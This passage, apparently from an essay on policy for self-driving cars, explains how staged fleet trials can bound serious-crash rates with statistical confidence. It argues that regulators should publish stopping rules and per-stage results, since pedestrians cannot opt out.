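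If those 100 cars drive for about 130 days without a serious crash, the company can rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. It could then increase the fleet to 1,000 cars. Another 130 days without a serious crash would show that the rate is no higher than that of human drivers, provided the software and the mix of roads stay the same. Rarer faults, such as passing a stopped school bus, could remain.

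Staging makes the experiment smaller, but it does not address Eriksson's point about the people in it, because a pedestrian at the junction cannot opt out of any stage. Before the first stage begins, the authority should therefore publish the rule for stopping the experiment. It should also publish the results of each stage before it allows the next.
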